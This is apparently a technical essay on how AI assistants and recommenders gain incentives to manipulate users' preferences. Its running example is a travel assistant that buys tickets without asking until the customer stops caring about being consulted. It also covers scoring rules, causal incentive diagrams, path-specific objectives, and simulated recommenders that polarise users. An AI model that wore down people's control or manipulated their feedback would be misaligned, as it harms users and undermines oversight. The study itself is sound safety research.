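| Current, with no influence allowed | Σ R(θₜ, t), over policies that leave the course of θ as it is under inactivity | ruled out | 20 |
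| Every version's | Σ R(θ, t) no lower than under inactivity for every θ, with no such policy better for one θ and worse for none | 10 for k = 3, 40 for k = 0 | 20 |

**Current preferences.** The argument for this rule is that the person living through a moment should judge it. The rule fails in the way Bob's case illustrates, and in the travel model it rewards bypassing from the fourth trip. It can also favor influence when both the old and new versions of a person prefer inaction. In another of the paper's examples, the old version gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the new version gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, the best policy under this rule influences the person twice and then stops, scoring 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for never influencing them. The new version's scores are the old one's plus 20, the same kind of constant that separated the loss version of control value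 from the bonus version.

**Final preferences.** People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the last version of a person score everything. But this lets the assistant change the person first and then be scored by the changed version. One step is enough with Bob, because the converted Bob gives 100 to the step that converted him. Two bypasses bring the travel customer's k down to 1, and she then scores both at 3, for a total of 6 compared with 4 for asking. Bypassing therefore scores higher overall from the second trip instead of the fourth, because her resentment on the early trips no longer counts.

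These two are the only rules under which the assistant gains by choosing its judge, and the only ones whose result depends on whether control value is a loss or a bonus. If it is a bonus, always asking wins under both, by 50 to 40 over ten trips. Under the other six rules, adding a constant to the scores of one version of the person adds the same amount to every option being compared, so it can't change which option wins.

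**Initial preferences.** The assistant never bypasses the customer who started at k = 3. But if her job changes and she would now rather not answer, it keeps asking her, which gives her 2 a trip instead of 4. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the assistant will convert him again whenever he drifts away from those beliefs. Updating the record periodically may not help, because once converted, Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

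Lock-in can also work against control. If the developers record a customer's preferences after an earlier assistant has worn her down to k = 0, the new assistant bypasses her from the start and continues even if she begins to care again. Suppose instead that they record her original preferences, with k = 3, and that customers who stop caring switch on automatic approval. Each automatic purchase then scores 1 instead of 2 by her original preferences, so the assistant has an incentive to stop her from relaxing.

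**Natural preferences.** This rule uses the preferences the person would have had at each step without the assistant, so that she can change at her own pace. If the travel customer's k would have fallen by 1 a trip anyway, the assistant scores higher by bypassing her from the third trip on. If k would have stayed at 3, it always asks. Under this rule, the assistant still pushes Derek into poetry, and it gets no credit for helping someone change for the better in ways she wouldn't have without it. The rule also leaves out how a person reacts to the assistant. If being bypassed raised a customer's k from 1 to 3, the assistant would still be scored using k = 1 and would go on bypassing her.

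**Privileged preferences.** If one version of a person is the right judge, it should judge everything, but it is hard to say which version that is. In the travel model, the assistant always asks if the developer sets k above 2 and always bypasses if k is below 2. Carroll and colleagues count attempts to correct people's cognitive biases as examples of privileged preferences. A developer who thinks it is a bias to want control beyond its practical use would set k to 0, and Bartling and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would overrule most people.

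The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people making their own decisions compromise by taking a weighted average of their different selves' values. If the original customer, with k = 3, gets weight w and the customer with k = 0 gets the rest, a bypass is worth 4 − 3w. Someone still has to choose w, and the assistant asks only if w is at least two thirds.

An assistant that optimizes one step at a time gets no reward for what it could later gain from a changed customer, so it keeps asking the customer with k = 3. But it bypasses the customer with k = 1, which lowers her k to 0. Ignoring the future therefore protects people only while they care enough about their own control, and it gives up whatever an assistant could achieve by planning ahead.

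Under a **no-influence rule**, the assistant serves current preferences but may not influence how they change. It keeps asking both the customer with k = 3 and the one with k = 1, even though the second would rather it didn't. The rule works this well only because asking doesn't change k at all. If a long run of questions made a customer even slightly more or less attached to control, the rule would forbid asking too, and the assistant would have to do nothing. In most of the paper's examples, the rule allows only inaction.

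**Every version's preferences.** Carroll and colleagues propose this last rule, ParetoUD, to allow influence that all versions of a person welcome. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both would rather have chosen something than stayed stuck, so the assistant may encourage either career. The rule generalises another of Pettigrew's ideas, that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it both before and after. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because the nudge may have manipulated them into giving it.

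The paper mainly criticizes ParetoUD for being too cautious, because Bob's two versions disagree so much that only inactivity passes. On the travel model, however, it is too permissive. Always bypassing the customer passes the test, since even a customer with k = 3 gets 1 from being bypassed and 0 from having no assistant. Always asking also passes, and because neither policy is better for every version, the rule does not settle which to use. A customer with k = 5, who loses 1 on each bypass, is hardly safer, since an assistant could bypass her on six trips out of ten and still leave her better off than with no assistant. If the comparison is instead with an assistant that always asks, only always asking passes.

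### Which rules resemble current training

Developers don't usually choose among these rules, but their training methods approximate some of them. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resembles scoring by current preferences, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

The usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by final preferences if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, when flattery or hidden information may already have swayed her. It resembles one-step scoring if each reply counts as a step. Training a chatbot on the sum of a user's ratings after every reply would be closer to scoring by current preferences, and training it on one rating at the end of the conversation would be closer to scoring by final ones. A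 system that learns what a user wants at the start and then trains on long simulated conversations resembles scoring by initial preferences.

These matches depend on strong assumptions. The system must infer the person's state from what it observes, different people must change in the same ways, and training must cover enough of them. Otherwise the learned reward is a mixture of many people at many moments, which works like a privileged θ* that nobody deliberately chose. Raters also often judge somebody else's conversation, and in that case the system's direct incentive is to influence the raters.

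A travel assistant trained on outsiders' ratings gains nothing directly when its customers stop caring about being consulted, but one trained on the sum of its customers' ratings of each trip does gain. If it is trained on a single rating that customers give all the trips at the end of the year, making them care less becomes worthwhile sooner.

### Judging the change itself

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no direct way to express a meta-preference, which is a preference about how one's own preferences may change. The customer can score bookings but has no direct way to say that she wants to keep caring who makes them.

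Later work has focused on this gap. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that developers need to understand what causes a change before they can respond to it. The examples of Bob and Diana suggest the same. The issue is already practical for moral views, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts that lasted at least two weeks. However, a moral judgement is not the same as a wish to be consulted.

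In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that Carroll and colleagues' rule, ParetoUD, is likely to recommend inactivity, because inactivity always satisfies it. But inactivity always satisfies only half the rule, the requirement that a policy be no worse than inactivity for any version of the person. The other half excludes inactivity whenever another policy is better for some version and worse for none. In the travel model, always asking is such a policy.

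Their own proposal gives up the search for the right judge. The assistant aims at its best estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, but only within limits on how it may change her. They suggest five:

- it should not stir up lasting conflict between her momentary wants, goals, identity and values;
- the person she becomes should endorse what happened;
- her preferences should not move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them;
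- her factual beliefs should not become less accurate;
- when the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

An assistant can get past most of these limits by wearing down a customer's control value. If she no longer minds being bypassed, she has less inner conflict between convenience and control, and at k = 0 she endorses every bypass, even though nobody has told her anything false. The limit on uncertainty might help, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it, and it wouldn't apply to an assistant that was sure it knew her preferences.

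That leaves the limit on how far her preferences may move, which caps the gap between her expected preferences under the assistant and under the baseline, both at each step and in total. In the travel model, if the baseline leaves k at 3 and the cap at each step is 2, the assistant could bypass her at most twice. That would earn it one point less than always asking, so it would no longer gain by wearing her down.

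Whether the limit detects a problem now depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of the caps, and treat both as partly moral decisions. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system. For a travel assistant, the baseline could similarly be a human agent who rings before buying. If the developer instead chose a rival assistant that never asks, the user's control value would fall just as far with the rival, so the limit would not detect a problem.

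## Removing the incentive by design and limiting influence

A cap on how far k may move forbids some behaviour that would otherwise score well. Instead of capping k, developers could change the score so that the assistant gains nothing when k falls. To do this, they need to know how a fall in k affects the score. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have developed a type of diagram that shows this.

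### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Some points stand for the agent's decisions, some for its rewards, and the rest for other relevant variables. In the travel example, one chain of arrows runs from the assistant's choice between asking and bypassing to the booking, then to the customer's satisfaction. Another runs from the same choice to her later control value, then to her satisfaction with later trips.

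Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive for short. An agent has one on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition with a thought experiment. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects it in every other way. If changing only the first copy changes the expected reward, the agent has a control incentive on the variable. In symbols, for every best-scoring policy π* there is some alternative decision d with

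E[U(X as it would be under d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and X is the variable.

This example treats the assistant's whole policy for the ten trips as one decision. With an asking cost of 5, always bypassing scores best, at 34. If only the copy of the policy that affects k changes to "always ask", the assistant still buys every ticket without asking, but k stays at 3 and the score drops to 10, so there is a control incentive on k. With an asking cost of 2, always asking scores best and earns 50 whatever happens to k, so there is no control incentive.

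Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram's arrows alone can rule out a control incentive. With a single decision, a control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect any reward. Whenever such a path exists, we can choose numbers that produce the incentive, for example by making each variable on the path copy the one before it.

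The test is more useful for ruling out an incentive than for confirming one. The travel assistant's diagram is the same whether the penalty for asking is 2 or 5, but only the higher penalty creates the incentive. The arrows also can't show how strong an incentive is.

The path has to start at the decision because an agent can't use something it has no way to affect. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier definition that ignored this. Under that definition, a chess program had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even though it couldn't make that happen. Likewise, the travel assistant would score higher if the customer had never cared about being asked, but it can't change how much she cared when she signed up.

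The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions using scores from another (the critic), which learns to predict the actual reward. Everitt and colleagues note in their post on causal incentives that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although the single-decision test does not detect an incentive to do so. The test could also miss the incentive in a travel assistant that picks each message by its predicted effect on subscription renewals.

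### The path-specific objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed training an agent on a score that leaves out the unwanted path. The real customer still changes in response to the assistant, but that change doesn't count toward the assistant's score. The procedure has four steps for the travel assistant.

1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, which the agent should not use as a means, and a robust part, S. Here Z is k, and S includes her bookings, calendar and budget.
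2. Choose a default action, ā. Here it is asking.
3. Work out the value Z would take under the default action. If the assistant asks, k stays at 3.
4. Score the action the assistant really takes, a, with everything in S responding as it normally would but Z held at its default value.

Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the agent maximises

U(π, Z_ā, a; ε),

where Z_ā is the value of the delicate part under the default action, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and ε stands for all the chance events.

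On a single trip with an asking cost of 5, bypassing a customer with k = 3 yields 1 and asking yields 2. Bypassing the customer now gains the assistant nothing on later trips, because those trips are also scored with k = 3, so it asks every time.

The objective builds on Judea Pearl's idea of a *path-specific effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through chosen paths. In the worked model, always bypassing beats always asking by 14 over ten trips. If k stayed at 3, always bypassing would lose by 10, because each bypass would yield 1, compared with 2 for asking. The fall in k adds 24, which turns that loss into the gain of 14. The path-specific objective counts the −10 but not the 24.

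Farquhar and colleagues use the diagram test in their proof. They cut every arrow from the agent's actions to later values of Z. They also cut the arrows from S to later values of Z, because otherwise the assistant could still influence k through the bookings. This leaves no directed path from the decision to Z, so there can be no control incentive on Z. The rest of the proof shows that an agent that maximizes the path-specific score also maximizes the ordinary score in the cut diagram.

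With k held at 3, it also no longer matters whether control value is a loss or a bonus. The assistant gains nothing by raising k either, so it has no reason to make her enjoy being consulted.

In the worked model, where only k connects one trip with the next, the path-specific assistant acts exactly like one that considers only the current trip. In a richer model, the two would differ. The path-specific assistant could choose a slightly more expensive fare in March to make an April ticket refundable, because that benefit runs through S and the assistant forgoes only benefits that run through k.

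### Choosing the default

Developers can recalculate the default course of k before each trip or calculate it once for the whole year. Suppose a technical fault makes the assistant bypass the customer twice, which lowers her k to 1. If the developers recalculate the default from her present state before each trip, the assistant now bypasses her by choice, because bypassing yields 3 and asking yields 2. Similarly, in an example from Farquhar and colleagues' paper, an agent that won't push a person off a path into a river to reach an ice cream will still use the path if the person falls in by accident. If the developers instead project k from the day the customer signed up, with asking as the default, the assistant keeps asking.

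Projecting k for the whole year makes the choice of default more important. If the default is a rival assistant that never asks, the projected k falls by 1 each trip, and the assistant bypasses her from the third trip on, as it would under the natural-preferences rule. Her real k may still be 3 by then, so the assistant starts lowering it by bypassing her, although it gains nothing from the change itself.

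### Effects that no experiment can isolate

These calculations are easy because the worked model specifies exactly how k affects satisfaction. For a real customer, a developer would have to estimate how satisfied she would be if the assistant had bypassed her in March but her control value had developed as if it had asked, a situation no customer is ever in. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments can't identify path-specific effects of this kind beyond a single time step.

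Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that even a randomised trial can't always isolate an action's effect along one causal path. The difficulty arises when the action affects a variable that then influences the outcome along two paths, only one of which the developer wants to count. In the travel case, that variable could be a ticket the customer never approved. The developer wants to count the ticket's effect on her later satisfaction through her calendar and budget, but not any effect it perhaps has by changing how much she minds being bypassed. Separating the two would require observing the same customer with the ticket's effect on her calendar and budget but without its effect on her attitude. A trial can't do this because it only compares customers who have such tickets with customers who don't.

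A simulation can, because it can replay the same chance events with a different action. Outside simulations, developers need further assumptions or an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default value of Z:

- simulate how it would develop under a trusted policy, such as always asking;
- use a rule for how it usually develops by itself;
- hold it at its current or initial value, if they expect little change.

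They consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled method. All three remove the control incentive even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the estimate doesn't depend, even indirectly, on what the agent does. But a wrong estimate can still take away the customer's say. If the developers set k to 1 when it is really 3, the assistant bypasses her on every trip and wears her down, even though it has no control incentive.

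### Freezing a model of the customer

Holding Z at a recorded value resembles a simpler proposal in *Agent Incentives* for stopping a recommender from changing its users to get clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggested training a separate model of each user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Changing the real user then no longer raises the reward, but the recommender still has a reason to find posts she likes.

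The model must predict what the user would click on if the recommender had not influenced her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it without the earlier posts. The same precaution matters for control value, because freezing can preserve the damage an earlier assistant did. If developers estimate k by averaging over ten trips on which that assistant always bypassed the customer, they get 0.6, and the new assistant bypasses her from the start.

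Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen model as a special case of their method. It takes less computation because it doesn't require simulating what would have happened under another policy. But like scoring by initial preferences, it ignores changes that the assistant didn't cause. Updating the model would capture those changes, but also those the assistant caused as a side effect.

### Wear without an incentive

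Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm through it. Using a path-specific objective to remove the incentive to influence a delicate state leads to safe behaviour only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

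Control value is subtle for two of the reasons Farquhar and colleagues list. There is no agreed ranking of its possible levels, and a reward may be unenforceable because altering the state removes the penalty for altering it. For example, a customer who has stopped caring about control doesn't complain that she has stopped. Control value is also manipulable in the worked model, where the assistant can reduce k to 0 in three trips.

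But in that model, every bypass lowers k, whatever the reason. The table shows the effect on a customer who starts at k = 3 and takes ten trips.

| Asking cost (q) | Asking yields | Bypassing yields at k = 3 | With the ordinary score | With the path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | always asks, k stays at 3 | always asks, k stays at 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | always bypasses, k falls to 0 | always asks, k stays at 3 |
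| 7 | 0 | 1 | always bypasses, k falls to 0 | always bypasses, k falls to 0 |

At an asking cost of 7, the two assistants behave identically. The path-specific assistant has no control incentive, because it would score just as well if bypassing the customer did not change k. It bypasses her because, at that asking cost, even a customer who cares about control is better off without questions on any given trip. She might agree with each decision and still object to their combined effect on her.

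The path-specific objective removes only the incentive to use k as a means. At this asking cost, there is still an incentive in the broader sense, which also covers side effects.

With v and k both at 3, the path-specific objective protects the customer as long as the asking cost, q, is below 6. If a one-tap approval screen cut q from 7 to 5, the assistant would go back to asking. If it cut q below 3, the assistant would ask even without that objective.

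It is an empirical question how stable real people's desire for control is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many sides, but they admit that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. They add that it could fail if the content a user finds most interesting happens to be the content that radicalises her. Similarly, an assistant's most convenient way of handling errands might happen to be the one that makes people stop wanting a say. In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues' objective reduced the drift of preferences but did not eliminate it.

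### Limits on total change

If side effects can wear k down, developers may want to restrict the change itself, whatever causes it. The limit that Kanwal and Tran place on preference change, which they call *bounded influence*, does this. With π for the assistant's policy, π₀ for the baseline and θ for the person's preferences, the gap it restricts is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here d is some measure of distance. Each Δ(t) must stay within a cap δ_max, and the sum of all Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B.

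Kanwal and Tran's formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, although they describe the cap as a limit on speed. This is an advantage for control value. If each bypass lowered k by only 0.1, a speed limit might never apply, and k would reach 0 after thirty bypasses. With a cap of 2 on the gap, the assistant has to stop after twenty, when it is still one point behind an assistant that always asks.

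The budget gives weaker protection. If we measure the gap at the start of each of the ten trips, always bypassing the customer uses 24, the same 24 that the assistant gains through k. A budget of 6, a quarter of that, would still let an assistant ask on the first six trips and bypass her on the last four, when the gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3. This earns the assistant 22 instead of 20 and takes her control value to 0 by the end. Early changes use more of the budget because they last, so the budget rewards delay.

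Both limits compare averages, so a company doesn't need to know how any particular customer would have turned out under the baseline. It can estimate the baseline average of k by randomly assigning some customers to an assistant that always asks. But averages can hide large changes. If bypassing lowered k from 3 to 0 in half the customers and provoked the other half into raising it from 3 to 6, the average would stay at 3 and the measured gap would be zero.

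A limit of this kind also gives the assistant a reason to manage the customer's attitude. Once k affects which policies are allowed, a path again runs from the assistant's actions through k to its objective. Suppose the customer grows more relaxed about bookings than customers with the baseline assistant do. An assistant close to its cap could stay within the limit by reminding her of everything that might go wrong if she didn't check. The path-specific objective gives the assistant no such reason, but it also doesn't limit how far her attitude drifts.

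Kanwal and Tran also distinguish the assistant's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how the assistant presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set this structure. An "always approve" button is part of it, so removing every incentive from the assistant's training wouldn't change the button's effect on control value. A limit on the total change would include that effect only if the baseline assistant lacked the button.

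Writing meta-preferences as separate constraints, as Kanwal and Tran do, lets a developer treat different decisions differently. A customer might be happy to lose interest in who books her Thursday flights but want to keep caring who plans her honeymoon. A single cap on k would apply equally to both losses, so the developer would need two caps to allow the first and forbid the second. The customer could set the caps herself, preferably before the assistant has had time to influence her choice.

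### When a fall in control value is legitimate

Two customers might both end up at k = 0. The first customer's assistant has asked her about three hundred bookings, and she would have changed two of them. The second customer turned confirmations on three times, but each time her assistant bought the next ticket without asking, and she stopped minding because it achieved nothing. Both assistants now get the same score, and a limit on how far k may move would treat the two changes alike.

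The good record would justify fewer checks by the first customer even if her control value had stayed the same, but it can also explain why her control value fell. Like Scanlon's diner, she may have disliked being bypassed partly because it implied that she couldn't decide for herself. After an assistant has consulted her three hundred times, an unrequested purchase may no longer imply that, which would remove one of her reasons to mind without anyone having worn her down.

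The second customer resembles the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. This is the central case in the philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases where people come to want only what they can get, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's desires, such as by practising being calmer about travel, and with learning from experience. Someone who has tried both options and learned which she prefers will tend to keep that preference when her options change, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns.

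This suggests testing whether both customers' control value recovers when they have an assistant that reliably asks. If the second customer starts to care again once her answers make a difference, her indifference was probably resignation. If k stays at 0, the test is less informative, because she may have learned that she really doesn't mind, or the assistant may have worn her down so thoroughly that restoring the option no longer helps. A test based only on reversal would therefore miss the most complete cases of manipulation.

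Elster's critics object that adapting to one's circumstances is often sensible. Donald Bruckner, for example, defends many adaptive preferences as rational and would separate good ones from bad by the person's own appraisal. A traveller who can't afford a human agent may do well to stop wishing for one. But someone who has come to care less about control may approve of that change because she now cares less. At k = 0, the second customer can sincerely say that she doesn't mind having become indifferent. Her approval would mean more if she gave it knowing that the assistant had ignored her settings three times.

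Nora Ammann, writing on what she calls the value change problem, also looks at how values change and not only at the values that result. On her account, a change is suspect to the extent that it undermines a person's ability to determine how her own values develop. The first customer could have refused any of the three hundred bookings or asked for fewer or more questions. The second tried to correct the course three times and failed. This explains the difference between them better than comparing their final attitudes does, but it is hard to score. Developers could at least record whether the assistant obeyed requests for more control, and whether the customer knew she could make them.

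The preferences a person starts with can also be suspect. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship which finds that unequal power shapes people's preferences, including those about obedience and self-advocacy. Someone who has spent years under a domineering employer may not value control at all when she starts using an assistant. Freezing her preferences would preserve that indifference, and so would a baseline in which the assistant does nothing. Kanwal and Tran concede that such a baseline is insufficient where a person's existing preferences reflect structural harm. An assistant that tried to restore her wish for control would need a view of how much people ought to care about it, but path-specific objectives are meant to let developers avoid making that judgement.

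### Assistants that learn from several people

So far each customer has had one assistant, and no other assistant has had a reason to influence her. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) considers several people, each with an assistant that learns what its own person wants by watching what people do. One assistant may then gain by interfering with another person's feedback, because this changes what that person's assistant learns and therefore how it acts.

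In Ward's example, two people want different mixtures of two vaccines. Each can state a preference, and the assistants then make the vaccines. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user to stop her from giving feedback, so her assistant doesn't know what she wants.

Colleagues who share a travel budget could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose Anna's assistant can get her a better seat if Ben stops objecting to cheap ones. Her assistant then benefits if Ben comes to care less about being asked, even if Ben's own assistant has no control incentive on his preferences. Giving Ben's assistant a path-specific objective doesn't change the incentive for Anna's assistant. Her assistant would need its own path-specific objective that treats Ben's control value as delicate too.

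Ward proposes building a *shared value prior* into each assistant, which is an assumption that all people want similar things. Anna's assistant can then learn about what she wants from Ben's choices, so it has a reason to observe them undisturbed. It will interfere only if influencing Ben is worth more to it than the information. In an invented example where silencing Ben is worth 2 to the assistant and his honest answers are worth 3, it leaves him alone.

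Like the information value of asking, the protection shrinks as the assistant learns. Once Ben's answers are worth only 1, the assistant does better by silencing him. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a comment and called the remedy temporary at best. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward agreed that both were problems and suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time. Ward's post lists other drawbacks, including that an assistant might interrogate people to extract as much information as possible.

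Assuming that colleagues care about similar things could also spread a loss of control value from one person to another. If another assistant has made Ben indifferent to being asked, Anna's assistant may treat his indifference as evidence that she is indifferent too, and start acting without asking her.

Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make its target behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what the target wants, then an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from her behaviour. Real manipulators have less power, so the loss of information will usually be smaller. The problem can arise even when no manipulation has happened, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has. For example, a developer who sees a customer accept every unrequested purchase can't tell whether the assistant manipulated her unless there is a record of what she wanted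 before she started using it.

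## Simulated recommenders and penalties for shifting preferences

Researchers who simulate users write the users' preferences themselves, so they have a record of them and can check at any time how far a system has shifted those preferences. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups used simulated users to test whether recommenders learn to change what people like, and whether training them on a different score would prevent this. The simulated users had tastes in articles or political posts but no wish to be consulted. The training problem still has the same form as the travel assistant's.

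### When selection rewards what training ignores

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training a recommender only on the next click may not protect users if developers also select among several systems. They started with a simple game in which one move takes half a point from the player now and adds a full point in the next round. A learner scored only on the current round should avoid the move, and with ordinary training it did.

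Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often made the move that lowered their current reward but raised their later reward, even though each learner's own training still counted only the current round. One reason is that learners that had made this move earlier were already collecting the higher reward when the algorithm compared them, so it copied them.

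The same could happen with the travel assistant. Suppose a company runs twenty versions, trains each on the current trip alone, and after every ten trips replaces the worst four with copies of the best four. On the tenth trip, a version that always asks scores 2, while a version that happens to have bypassed its customers from the start scores 4, because they no longer mind. The company would copy the version that bypasses, even though no version was trained on results beyond a single trip.

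Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and she clicks on an article according to her interests. Her interest in the top article's type then rises, and users of her type visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Selection among twenty small neural networks made the recommenders more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Recommenders with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the effect.

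The mix of users also changed, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps. An assistant's customers could change in the same way. Suppose half of them have a control value of k = 3 and half have k = 0. If those with k = 3 leave because they resent being bypassed, the average drops from 1.5 to 0 even though no individual's k has changed. A company that tracked only the average would mistake these departures for a change in attitude.

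Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to other learners. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site. For the travel assistant, rotating customers among versions would protect only those who still care enough about their own control. Every version would bypass a customer with k = 1, because doing so scores higher on the current trip alone.

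In 2022 Farquhar and colleagues used the same news site to test their path-specific objective, which excludes from the score whatever a system gains by changing a chosen variable. They chose users' interests as the variable but still let the recommender gain by building loyalty. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than with the ordinary score, accuracy was barely lower, and training time rose by less than 15 percent. Context swapping initially reduced drift more, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually increased drift.

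Accuracy increases drift because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, and on this site each showing raises their interest. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A recommender on this site can therefore change people even when it has no control incentive, as the travel assistant does at an asking cost of 7.

### A recommender that provokes its users

The news site's users come to like whatever they see, so a recommender can change their preferences without any strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a case in which the recommender has to give up clicks at first to change users' preferences. It makes thirty recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. A moderate left-wing user starts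 at 30 percent for the left-wing source, 25 percent for the centrist one and 10 percent for the right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's posts later, up to a limit of 75 percent.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used the same strategy on types of user that weren't in its training. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it could show them would have raised their later clicks.

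A much cruder recommender earned about as much. It picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had done best. Even so, training repeatedly produced the strategy that polarised users. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this worrying because a harmless strategy would have earned almost as much. But they had chosen a learning method that provably finds the best strategy in a problem this small. They avoided deep Q-learning, which is closer to industrial practice, because it might have settled on a good harmless strategy instead. The experiment shows that provoking users can be the best strategy and that a program can discover it. It is weaker evidence about whether a commercial system would find so small an advantage among millions of noisy clicks.

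Their paper also gives a test for whether a system exploits its influence. Developers train the system once in the real problem and once in a version where its actions don't affect preferences, and it fails if it behaves differently in the two. With an asking cost of 5, the travel assistant fails because it bypasses the customer when bypassing lowers k but asks her when k stays at 3. With an asking cost of 7, it passes because it bypasses her in both versions, although her k still falls to 0 in the real problem. Developers can run this test only in simulation, since they have no real customers whose attitudes are guaranteed not to change.

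### Predicting how a recommender will change people

In all of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules of preference change by hand. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues tried to learn the rules from records of what users saw and chose, so that a company could estimate a new recommender's influence before releasing it. Their method has four steps.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her present preferences as a set of probabilities.
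2. A fixed formula turns those preferences into predictions about what she will pick next. The probability of picking an item is proportional to how common it is in the feed, multiplied by e^(β·x·u), where x describes the item, u her preferences and β how consistently she follows them.
3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the recorded ones.
4. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a feed, draw a simulated pick, add both to the history and repeat.

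The network needs the formula that links preferences to choices, but not a description of how preferences change. In the experiments, a moderately wrong formula did little damage, while a more seriously wrong one made the estimates worse. This requirement is hard to meet for control value because, as shown earlier, a customer's choices can be the same under the loss and bonus versions of k even though the assistant's incentives are opposite. Also, if an earlier assistant never asked her anything, its records contain no choices about being asked.

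Carroll and colleagues also simulated the users, so that they could check their estimates against known preferences. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. Preferences and items are represented as directions on a circle, and a user is more engaged the closer an item is to her preferences. Users' preferences start around 130 degrees. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and much more consistently when they are near 270. A recommender therefore gains if it can move users' preferences to 270 degrees.

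At each step, the simulated users tend to adopt preferences that will make their expected feed more engaging. Carroll and colleagues took this idea from an economic theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021). The idea also suggests why bypassing might lower control value. A customer who expects her assistant to keep buying tickets without asking has a reason to stop minding, because she will be more satisfied if she does. But the simulation assumes that people adapt in this way and doesn't test it.

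### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues wanted to measure unwanted preference change without treating every change as bad. They compared users' preferences with two reference points, their initial preferences and their *natural preferences*. Ideally, natural preferences would be those of someone with access to all content and full control over how their tastes develop. Because nobody can collect data on such a person, they instead used the preferences that users develop with a random feed.

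Their penalised objective adds up three scores for everything the recommender shows:

Σ [r(uₜ) + w₁ · r(u₀) + w₂ · r(uₜ^random)].

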